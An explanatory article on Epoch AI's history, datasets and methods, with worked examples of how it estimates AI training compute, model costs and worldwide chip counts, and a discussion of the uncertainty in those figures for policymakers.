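# Epoch AI as a Source of Data for Governments

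## What is Epoch AI, and why do governments use its figures?

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organization based in San Francisco that collects and publishes data on artificial intelligence. Its staff estimate how much computing power went into individual AI models, how many AI chips exist and who owns them, and how well new models do on tests. Anyone can download the results for free. Government departments and international agencies quote them, largely because most have no comparable figures of their own.

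Statistical offices count investment, electricity use and trade in semiconductors, but they don't track how much computation companies use to train AI models, who holds the chips that do this work, or how fast training computation and chip holdings are growing. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, before anyone uses it. A ministry would want these figures when planning power supply for data centers, for example, or drafting a rule that applies only to the largest models. Companies mostly keep their own figures private.

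The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scoring of AI companies by academics at Stanford and other universities, gives some idea of how much AI companies keep private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Some of the fall may come from the scoring itself, since the team changed its criteria substantially and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But at least one company, AI21 Labs, disclosed its training compute in 2024 and not in 2025, though it was among the three highest scorers. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes the entire industry as opaque about training compute and notes that many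 of the areas where companies score poorly have been weak for three years.

Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI, argues in its *What is Epoch?* (2025) that information about AI will by default stay with a few people who work closely on the technology, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. He gives this gap as the reason Epoch AI exists.

### From spare-time project to nonprofit

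Sevilla began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020. According to Henshall's (2024) Time magazine profile, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, he looked for a systematic analysis of recent trends in machine learning and found that nobody was doing one. He and Pablo Villalobos, who had heard him speak about AI at their old high school, went through hundreds of academic papers in their spare time and recorded how much computing power and data each significant model had used. Sevilla then paused the doctorate and put out a call for volunteers, and by 2021 he had a group.

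Earlier estimates of how fast training compute was growing relied on very little data. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI looked at 15 systems and concluded that the computing power used for training doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. A later analysis added seven newer models and found a doubling time of over two years, or growth of at most about 40% a year. An official could have used either estimate to predict future growth. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser used the 3.4-month figure to project training costs in a 2022 report, and concluded that growth at that pace could not last.

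The volunteers published their answer in February 2022 in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). They assembled data on 123 milestone systems, about three times as many as any earlier dataset, and found that training compute had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, or grown about fourfold a year. They attributed the earlier disagreement to small samples and to fitting a single line to what they considered two separate trends. They also released the dataset so that others could rerun the analysis or use the data for other purposes.

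The paper did well enough for Sevilla to look for philanthropic money, and at a retreat in April 2022 the group decided to become an organization. Epoch AI gives its founding year as 2021 on some of its pages and 2022 on others, depending on whether it counts the volunteer period. The founding notice, *Announcing Epoch*, names seven founders and states a narrower mission than today's. The group wanted to clarify when and how "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with as large an effect on society as the industrial revolution. It used data on past models to make those forecasts. Three years later, Sevilla described the mission as improving society's understanding of where AI is heading, and the data collection as an open-source intelligence program. Epoch AI still makes forecasts, but most outsiders now come for its databases.

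In its first years, Epoch AI had no legal identity of its own. Its fiscal sponsor, the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, received donations and handled administration for it. In early 2025, Epoch AI became an independent 501(c)(3), the usual American form of tax-exempt charity, with a four-member board that includes Sevilla. By then, two other founders had left. Marius Hobbhahn had started Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and Tamay Besiroglu had taken three colleagues with him to Mechanize, a company that makes data for automating work.

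Epoch AI is still a small organization. In 2023, when it was called Epoch, it had 13 people, equivalent to nine full-time staff, and a first grant of $1.96 million. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) counts 21 full-time staff, $5 million in spending (70% more than in 2024) and $10.3 million raised from donors and collaborators. That year it released four new data collections, 38 short analyses each built around a single chart, 40 newsletter issues, and 14 full reports and papers.

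The mix of Epoch AI's publications has changed as well as the volume. The number of reports and papers fell by 30% from 2024, while the number of short analyses, which Epoch AI calls Data Insights, nearly tripled. In a Data Insight from October 2026, Epoch AI puts the doubling time of new AI computing capacity worldwide at nine months. Officials who quote Epoch AI's figures are now probably more likely to be quoting a Data Insight, which is current and quick to read but contains much less explanation than a paper.

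### The quantities involved

Most of the figures depend on a few concepts. Mechanically, a language model is a very long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training sets their values. Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia presented in 2021, has 530 billion parameters, hence the "530B" in its name.

Training runs text through the model and slightly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The model reads the text in *tokens*, units that average about three quarters of an English word, so a novel of 75,000 words comes to about 100,000 tokens.

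Every pass takes many additions and multiplications. Each one is a floating-point operation, or *FLOP*, and the total over all of training is the model's *training compute*. FLOP is an amount, like liters, and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. There may be larger runs, since many developers disclose nothing. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about two billion years to do as many as Grok 4's training took.

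Sevilla and colleagues named compute, data and better algorithms as three drivers of progress in machine learning, and chose to track compute because it is the easiest to measure. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. But compute is a stand-in for capability, and two models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal in what they can do.

*AI chips* are processors designed to do this arithmetic in bulk. Their computing power varies widely, so Epoch AI converts them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The world total had passed 15 million by early January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and running all the chips would take over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses.

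A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models to compare them. Some benchmarks are small. For example, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build, has 50 problems.

### The datasets

Epoch AI's data hub opened with two datasets, one of which covered just over 800 historically significant models. It now lists fifteen collections. The table shows the nine that a policy reader is most likely to encounter. The others cover subjects such as company finances, chip components, biology models and polls on how people use AI.

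| Dataset | What it counts | Size or scope |
|---|---|---|
| AI Models | Machine learning systems since 1950, with training compute, parameters, data and cost | Over 3,200 models |
| Benchmarks | Scores of leading models | Over 40 benchmarks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | One overall score per model | At least four benchmark results behind each score |
| Machine Learning Hardware | Types of AI chip, with specifications and prices | Over 170 chips |
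| GPU Clusters | Large installations of AI chips, including supercomputers | Over 500 clusters |
| AI Data Centers | Large sites, with power capacity, location and construction dates | Largest known site: about 700,000 H100-equivalents |
| AI Chip Sales | Chips sold, by type and designer | Five designers at launch in January 2026 |
| AI Chip Owners | Computing power that companies own | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together: about 71% of the world total at the end of 2025 |
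| AI Chip Users | Computing power that developers use, whether they own or rent it | Five developers |

Epoch AI warns in the notes to its ownership data that most of the leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. A developer that rents all its chips would not appear in that data, however much computing it does, so anyone comparing developers needs the figures on who uses the chips.

The models database also has overlapping subsets, so a count means little without the name of the subset. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), a *frontier model* ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and a *large-scale* model took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. A *notable* model meets at least one of several criteria, such as state-of-the-art results, many citations or wide use. A count of a country's notable models therefore includes only those that Epoch AI's staff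 have found and judged to qualify, and the country may well have produced others.

All of this comes under a Creative Commons Attribution license (CC BY 4.0), which lets anyone copy, republish and adapt the data if they credit the source. A finance ministry, for example, can put a chart in a budget document without asking permission or paying. The exception is Epoch AI's records on Chinese GPU clusters, which it keeps private to protect its sources. Outsiders therefore cannot check the Chinese side of the comparison with the United States cluster by cluster.

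### How the figures reach officials

Some governments simply cite Epoch AI. Henshall reports that the Dutch government did so in its 2024 vision on generative AI, as did an international scientific report on AI safety that the British government commissioned. In its impact report, Epoch AI also points to two 2025 publications, the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* and a US Federal Reserve note on AI competition among advanced economies. Citations like these are the easiest to check because the document and the dataset are both public.

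Officials also get figures directly from Epoch AI's staff. Some of this work is paid, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the EU AI Office, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ARIA, a British research funding agency, among its clients. Other work is free. In 2025 the staff briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, as well as congressional staffers and the British government's AI directorate. Much less of this work is public. Sevilla says that Epoch AI prioritizes projects with public results but makes exceptions, such as when advising a government on a sensitive subject. For ARIA, it wrote a private report and published the data it had gathered in the process.

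The remaining channel is reuse by other publishers, which is easy to overlook because Epoch AI's name appears only in a credit line. Our World in Data, a free website of charts on long-run global trends, has a page titled *Cumulative number of large-scale AI models by domain since 2017*, whose suggested citation includes "Data adapted from Epoch". The Stanford AI Index, a yearly compilation of statistics on AI, worked with Epoch AI on a report about the cost of AI development. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who also co-wrote the transparency index, told Epoch AI that his colleagues at the AI Index use Epoch AI's material extensively. Think tanks reuse it too. The KIRA Center relied heavily on the cluster data for a report on Germany's computing capacity, which then informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

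A briefing paper can therefore cite the AI Index, Our World in Data and Epoch AI for the same claim and still have only one source, so an error in Epoch AI's estimate would appear in all three.

Epoch AI may have no close alternative. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Time in 2024 that no other database in the world was as exhaustive and rigorous, and Sevilla says he knows of no other organization in the same niche. Neither is disinterested, since Heim belonged to Epoch AI's founding group and was still affiliated with it when he spoke to Time. Our World in Data and the AI Index provide better evidence, because both specialize in publishing statistics and still went to Epoch AI for data.

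### What it will not do

Epoch AI's *For press* describes the organization as "nonadvocacy". On its funding page, Epoch AI says it does not lobby or advocate for specific policies. In a 2025 statement, Sevilla said that it is not a policy think tank and will not make official policy recommendations, though staff may give their personal opinions. Epoch AI also says it is neutral on whether faster progress in AI would be good or bad, and its staff disagree on the question. Some of its readers seem to accept that it is neutral. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said in Epoch AI's survey that all camps in Washington's federal policy circles trust it, though Epoch AI chose which survey answers to print.

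Epoch AI is neutral about policy, but it has not always published everything. In the discussion under *Announcing Epoch*, the team recalled dropping a project or cutting information from an article at least three times, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the organization now publishes all of its research by default.

Epoch AI does have one standing request, which is for more data. Its paper *Please Report Your Compute* asks machine learning researchers to state how much compute they used, and mentions among the benefits that regulators could then base rules on the figure. The request is addressed to researchers, not lawmakers, so it fits the policy, though only narrowly.

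Describing a policy's consequences is harder to separate from giving advice when a law already depends on such figures. Epoch AI's own example is a rule that applies only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Its staff might publish an estimate of how many developers the rule will cover, and point out that the threshold will have to rise to keep that number small. Epoch AI regards this as describing a consequence, but a legislator who already wants a narrow rule will hear it as advice.

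## How does Epoch AI estimate what it took to train a model?

Many of the training-compute figures in Epoch AI's database are estimates, because AI developers disclose so little. Some are easy to check with a calculator, such as the one for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024 along with most of the relevant details. For *closed models*, whose developers offer access but don't release the parameters, Epoch AI may have little evidence beyond test scores or a remark by a chief executive.

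### What is in the database

A model qualifies for the database if it has reliable documentation, learns from data, and has been trained. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* illustrates the last condition with two early cases. The database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, but not a theoretical work on the same kind of system, because that work reports no trained model.

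The bar for a notable model is higher. It has to meet at least one of these criteria:

- over 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- over a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of real interest, usually shown on a recognized benchmark;
- comparable historical significance;
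- a judgment by Epoch AI's staff that it is as notable as models that qualify in other ways.

The cost criterion gets stricter as training gets more expensive. If Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, as Epoch AI estimates, a model must now have cost about $4.9 million to qualify on cost alone.

Epoch AI has also changed some definitions without updating every page. Its data explorer still lists 1,000 citations as the threshold. An April 2025 version of the explorer defined frontier models as the top five rather than the top ten, and the current list of data fields still uses five. Anyone comparing counts from different years should check which definition applied. The cutoff for the large-scale subset stays at 10²³ FLOP.

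The database held 3,545 models on June 13, 2026. Epoch AI's *Records*, probably from slightly later, counts 3,731, of which 1,128 are notable and 138 are frontier models. A third group, which overlaps with these two, contains 521 models that reached or may have reached 10²³ FLOP. Only 1,429 entries (38%) have a figure for training compute, so a chart of training compute leaves out the rest. Parameter counts are more common (64%) and cost estimates much rarer (6%). Some of the gaps in the compute data are temporary. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, staff add entries almost daily and sometimes work out the compute later.

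Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence grade. Since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, each grade has stood for a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

| Grade | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | The developer reported the figure, or everything needed except how efficiently the chips ran |
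| Likely | 10 times higher or lower | MedBERT: one chip for one week, but in an unknown number format |
| Speculative | About 31 times higher or lower | GPT-4: training time and hardware known only from secondhand reports |

These ranges are wide. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, and a factor of 31 either way gives a range from about 7×10²³ to 6.5×10²⁶. The upper end is higher than its estimate for Grok 4, and hardly anyone would defend either end. The grades are more useful for deciding which entries to leave out of an analysis than as error bars for a particular model. About 95% of entries have a grade, but this only means that staff filled in the field, not that 95% of entries are reliable. Each grade applies to whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain.

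Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* explains how staff check entries, though the procedure may have changed since the guide was last edited in February 2024. A reviewer makes sure that the required fields are complete, that the values look reasonable next to those of similar models and models from the same year, and that the confidence grade fits, but doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation. The database manager also arranges periodic spot checks, and staff label an entry "Wrong" if they find a mistake they can't yet correct. As described, these checks would catch a misplaced decimal point but could easily miss a bad assumption that happened to give a plausible number. Staff also record their evidence and arithmetic in public notes fields, which is probably the better safeguard because outsiders can then check the reasoning.

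### Counting the operations

Epoch AI prefers to count operations directly when it knows enough about the model and its data. For each token in the training text, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. This *forward pass* produces the model's prediction. A *backward pass* then works out how to adjust the parameters, and takes about twice as much arithmetic, because the computer has to trace the error back to each parameter and also to the preceding layer of the model. So the backward pass adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six:

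training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains the model on the same text several times, each pass counts toward the estimate. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given token. Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only these active parameters, so using the advertised total gives too high an answer.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the number of parameters is in the name. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, gives the training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation is:

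6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP

The 6 is an approximation. It leaves out the arithmetic that relates each token to earlier ones, because that depends on the length of the text as well as on the parameters. NVIDIA publishes a fuller count for this model, 2.17×10¹⁶ FLOP for one training sequence of 8,192 tokens. The shortcut gives 1.99×10¹⁶, which is about 8% too low, a small error compared with the others in this section.

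### Counting chips and hours

The other main method ignores the model and looks at the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations a chip can do per second. Training runs fall well short of it because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Utilization* is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large runs. Developers often don't report it, which is the main reason Epoch AI trusts this method less.

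Meta published the hours. Its model card, a fact sheet that developers release with a model, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* reproduces it. Chips and time are already combined in that number, so it only needs converting to seconds, which gives 1.11×10¹¹. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Chips running at full speed throughout would have done 1.1×10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilization, the middle of Epoch AI's range, the answer is:

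1.11×10¹¹ seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.4×10²⁵ FLOP

| Llama 3.1 405B | Result |
|---|---|
| Counting operations | 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware at 30% utilization | 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware at 40% utilization | 4.4×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware at 50% utilization | 5.5×10²⁵ FLOP |

The hardware estimate is about 16% higher than the other estimate if we assume 40% utilization, and the two match at about 35%. I would not expect closer agreement, since the hardware method requires guessing the utilization.

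The two methods use almost entirely separate inputs, the amount of training text and the number of chip-hours, so their agreement is good evidence that the arithmetic works. They also give similar results for Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, for which Epoch AI records 8.4×10²³ FLOP from counting operations and 7.7×10²³ from the hardware. But Meta published nearly everything about both models, and the hardest estimates are for models whose developers published less.

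A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and developers sometimes don't report which one they used. For MedBERT, that omission alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI now uses a language model to help classify number formats, and it got 4% wrong in a test on 192 models.

### Grok 4: an estimate from vague statements

In September 2025, Epoch AI published an estimate of the resources xAI used to train Grok 4 at its Colossus data center in Memphis. xAI had made public statements about the resources behind its previous model, Grok 3. Epoch AI started from Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up training for Grok 4, and estimated that the training took 246 million H100-hours, about eight times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

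Epoch AI's total of about 5×10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 is higher than the usual calculation from hours would give. At 30–50% utilization and 16-bit speed, 246 million hours come to between 2.6×10²⁶ and 4.4×10²⁶ FLOP, and reaching 5×10²⁶ would take a utilization of about 57%. xAI may have done some of the training in an 8-bit format, in which the H100 is twice as fast, but that is a guess. The total is also hard to reconcile with a list that Epoch AI compiled around mid-2025, which gives Grok 3 as 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP. That would make Grok 4's total less than 10% larger, despite the assumed scale-up. Both discrepancies are smaller than a factor of two, so they matter little on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude, but they matter more when comparing two models to see which used more compute.

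Epoch AI estimated the cost in two ways. Pricing the estimated H100-hours at a rental rate of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives a median of $490 million. Spreading the purchase price of the chips over their useful life, and adding electricity, also gives $490 million. The match doesn't confirm the estimate of H100-hours, because both calculations use it. If xAI used half as many hours, both results would be about double the true cost. Epoch AI used the same hours to derive its figures of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, 750 million liters of water and 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide, so those would also be about double the true amounts.

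Epoch AI acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about the FLOP and the hours but gives no range for either. Varying only the rental price gives a range of roughly $470 million to $540 million, which is far too narrow because it treats the hours as known. Under Epoch AI's grading rules, an estimate with an assumed scale-up would be hard to rate as Confident, so the range for Grok 4 is probably at least a factor of three in each direction, or about 1.7×10²⁶ to 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP.

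### Estimating from test scores, and how accurate it is

For some closed models, Epoch AI knows neither the size of the training data nor the hardware, so it estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, staff fit an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute they know. They use each curve to estimate the closed model's compute from its score, then take the median across benchmarks. Because developers learn to get the same performance from less compute, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

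Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute it knew, treating that compute as unknown. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, while the one for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low. European law uses 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold, and two of the seven estimates that Epoch AI lists were above it when the real figure was below it. One was for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9×10²⁴ FLOP but estimated at 1.5×10²⁵.

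The test included only models whose developers had released enough information to calculate their compute. The method may do worse on closed models if their developers have better data or training techniques, because it would overestimate the compute used to train a more efficient model.

Comparing the estimates with figures that developers disclosed later would be a better test, but developers of closed models have disclosed very little. The nearest thing is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate that the model took 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took about as much compute, and its chip-hours would cost around $60 million at $2 an hour. So Amodei's remark fits the estimate, but it would also fit an estimate half as large. Epoch AI treated a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet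 as consistent with anything from 1.1×10²⁵ to 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

The startup Inflection provided another partial check when it said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Given Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4×10²⁴ FLOP. But Inflection had reported 1.0×10²⁵ FLOP for its previous, weaker model, so Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much. If that assumption and the 40% are both right, GPT-4 took at least 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's estimate. This small correction depends on Inflection having known how much compute OpenAI used.

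Neither case shows a large error, though both are too imprecise to rule one out. The estimates for closed models look reasonable as orders of magnitude, but there is little evidence that they are more accurate than that.

### Which models are missing

Models without public documentation are missing from Epoch AI's data, including those that a company trains and uses only internally and presumably most of what militaries and intelligence agencies build. The notability criteria favor models that attract citations, compete on well-known benchmarks or have many users. A specialized model that a hospital network uses every day might meet none of them. When a developer releases several sizes of the same model, Epoch AI prefers the one that took the most compute, which raises the typical compute figure.

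Epoch AI considers its coverage best for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 language models and 536 vision models. Its coverage of audio models is probably less complete. It has 215 models from before 2010, drawn mostly from textbooks and reviews. Prominent new models usually appear within days, but others can take months, so the most recent part of any chart is likely to be incomplete.

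These gaps also affect projections. When Epoch AI forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds, it warned that its totals would probably be too low for thresholds far below the compute used to train the largest models. Models just above such a threshold are no longer remarkable, so they are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation.

Epoch AI has more trouble finding Chinese models than others, but it can often estimate their training compute more precisely. For its mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it searched exhaustively through the releases of seven companies, of which only ByteDance was Chinese. It looked for other Chinese models on two China-focused leaderboards, so it could have missed a large model that nobody had submitted to either. Four of the 33 models on the list are Chinese, and three of those have high-precision estimates because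 Epoch AI could calculate their compute from parameters and training data. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has a high-precision estimate. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that might have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, including the Chinese video models Kling and Seedance.

Of the 33 estimates on the list, nine are high-precision, 14 are low-precision and ten are speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no number, only a judgment that training compute was probably above 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI took the figure directly from the developer for only one model, Inflection-2.

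### The closed models of 2026

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a training-compute estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Its July 2026 summary still listed the training run for Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known. The ten Data Insights that Epoch AI published between mid-September and mid-November cover topics such as chip shipments, polls and test scores. One ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but none estimates how much compute OpenAI used to train it.

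Part of the reason is that developers disclose less. Another part is that training itself has changed. Developers now put more effort into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. This causes trouble for all three methods:

- **Counting operations.** The model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, and writing takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter for each token. The full six apply only to attempts that the developer then trains on. An estimate therefore needs the number of tokens written and the number used, and developers rarely publish either.
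- **Chips and hours.** The formula still holds, but chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they process it in bulk. The usual 30–50% may be too high for this part of training.
- **Test scores.** Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, owe part of their scores to compute that they use after training. Epoch AI therefore doesn't apply the method to them, and its list gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3.

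The database has a field for the compute used in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but Epoch AI has filled it in for only 260 entries. A DataHub copy from March 2026 also has a field for post-training (the stages after the main training run, including reinforcement learning).

Training compute has also become a poorer guide to how much a company spent on developing a model. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5 probably used more once experiments were included. The database covers only the final training run. Epoch AI compared AI companies and found that final runs account for a small fraction of the compute used for research and development. The share was about 12% at the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its main video models, close to OpenAI's share. A finance ministry that took $490 million as the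 cost of developing a model like Grok 4 could underestimate that cost by a large multiple.

Epoch AI has also started to estimate compute by company. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Companies reveal more about their chips and data centers than about individual models, so these estimates may stay more reliable than estimates for individual models as companies disclose less. They can show that OpenAI has enough capacity for a very large training run, but not how much of it went into GPT-6 Astra.

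## How does Epoch AI count chips, clusters and data centers?

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips exist worldwide from the revenue that most large chip designers report every quarter. It estimates how many are at a particular site from permits and satellite images, since a data center that draws as much power as a city is visible from space. Both methods require some guesses about prices, chip types or cooling equipment. Companies' later disclosures have confirmed some of the estimates and shown others to be wrong.

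### The chip catalog and the H100-equivalent

The simplest hardware dataset is the chip catalog, which Epoch AI had expanded to over 180 entries by November 2026. Its chip speeds come from manufacturers' data sheets, which are easy to misread. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers, Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a mode that doubles the nominal speed but that most AI work doesn't use, so those figures need halving. Chip names are easy to misread too. A GB200 "superchip" contains two AI chips, but "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 single chips, so reading it as 50,000 superchips would double the estimate.

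To compare chips, Epoch AI uses their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the format that it believes most leading developers now use for training. The H100 can do 1.979×10¹⁵ of these operations per second, so:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit speed ÷ 1.979×10¹⁵

Amazon's Trainium2 chip counts as about two-thirds of an H100, and each chip in one of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems counts as about 2.5. The unit reflects only arithmetic speed, so Nvidia's H200 counts the same as an H100 even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses the same unit for lack of a better one but acknowledges that memory and software also affect how useful a chip is.

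### Clusters

The GPU cluster database comes from work for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025). Pilz and colleagues found that the computing speed of the leading clusters had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling about every nine months, because owners used more and better chips. Power needs and hardware costs each doubled every year. If these trends continued, the largest cluster in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a summary that Human Progress reprinted.

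The same summary puts the American share of the dataset's computing power at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Companies' share rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The White House has used the cluster data too. However, the database covers only about 10–20% of the world's AI cluster computing power, so the American clusters in it make up about 8–15% of the world total. The 75% share holds worldwide only if the missing clusters are split between countries in the same way. If Chinese owners disclose less than American ones, China's real share is higher than 15%. The growth rates are probably more reliable, since the largest clusters are the hardest to hide.

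A cluster's location also doesn't determine who benefits from it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* explains that customers can use many of these systems remotely through cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists March 2026 as the cluster database's last update, while the data center records have recently changed every few days.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

The sales dataset avoids the sampling problem because it starts from each designer's total shipments. It covers the main AI chips of Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia, most of which don't publish unit numbers. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales takes quarterly revenue from computing products, splits it by chip type using what executives told investors, and divides each part by an estimated price.

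As a rough example, Nvidia reported $102.3 billion in computing revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. About 13% came from the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia made for China, and $11 billion from the new Blackwell generation. Nearly all the rest came from the H100 and H200.

| Chip | Revenue | Assumed price | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $78 billion | $28,200 | 2.8 million |
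| H20 | $13 billion | $12,200 | 1.1 million |
| Blackwell | $11 billion | $37,000 | 0.3 million |

The full model works quarter by quarter and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. Prices are the weakest input. Reported H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the rest of the server. Epoch AI assumes $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, and that range alone would put the estimate in the table's top row between 2.4 and 3.1 million chips.

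In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped four million H100s and H200s and three million Blackwell chips through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The staff had raised their price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly in light of Huang's statement, which weakens the close H100 and H200 match as evidence for the model. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure, possibly because the assumed prices are too high or because some of the revenue belongs to a different generation of chips. The staff decided that the results were close enough not to investigate the difference.

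### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts its estimate from Broadcom's accounts. In fiscal 2024, Broadcom had $12.2 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors, and roughly 65–70% of that came from custom chips. Meta, the other main customer, spent nearly $1 billion, which leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. To get a price per chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of materials and manufacturing and assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price. A TPU that costs $1,000 to make would then sell for $2,500. For the v7, a recent TPU, this method gives a price of $9,800 to $14,700. Two outside estimates, $12,000 and $13,000, fall within that range, but one research firm estimated only $8,000.

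The mix of TPU versions affects Epoch AI's estimates as much as the price does. When Epoch AI revised its model to assume that Google moved to advanced versions faster, its estimates rose by 36% for the computing power of all TPUs but by only about 5% for the number of chips.

Epoch AI's largest known correction was to its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In early January 2026, it estimated that 2.5 million were in use or delivered. A month later, Amazon said in its earnings release that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure and kept a note of its original estimate, which was about 1.8 times as high. It had extrapolated from an estimate of about a million chips at two Amazon data centers in Indiana and Mississippi. That estimate may well have been right, in which case the error came from guessing the two sites' share of all Trainium2 chips.

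Epoch AI has to rely on other people's estimates for Huawei. For 2025, these range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 Ascend chips, which may include only chips made entirely within China, to about 805,000. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, does publish the number of units it sells.

### Owners, users and components

Another dataset divides the chips among their owners. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held a 71% share at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The dataset behind *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives 90% ranges for chip use by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The components dataset covers an earlier stage of the supply chain, estimating how much advanced manufacturing capacity, chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory the chip designers use. Each of these can limit how many chips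 the designers deliver.

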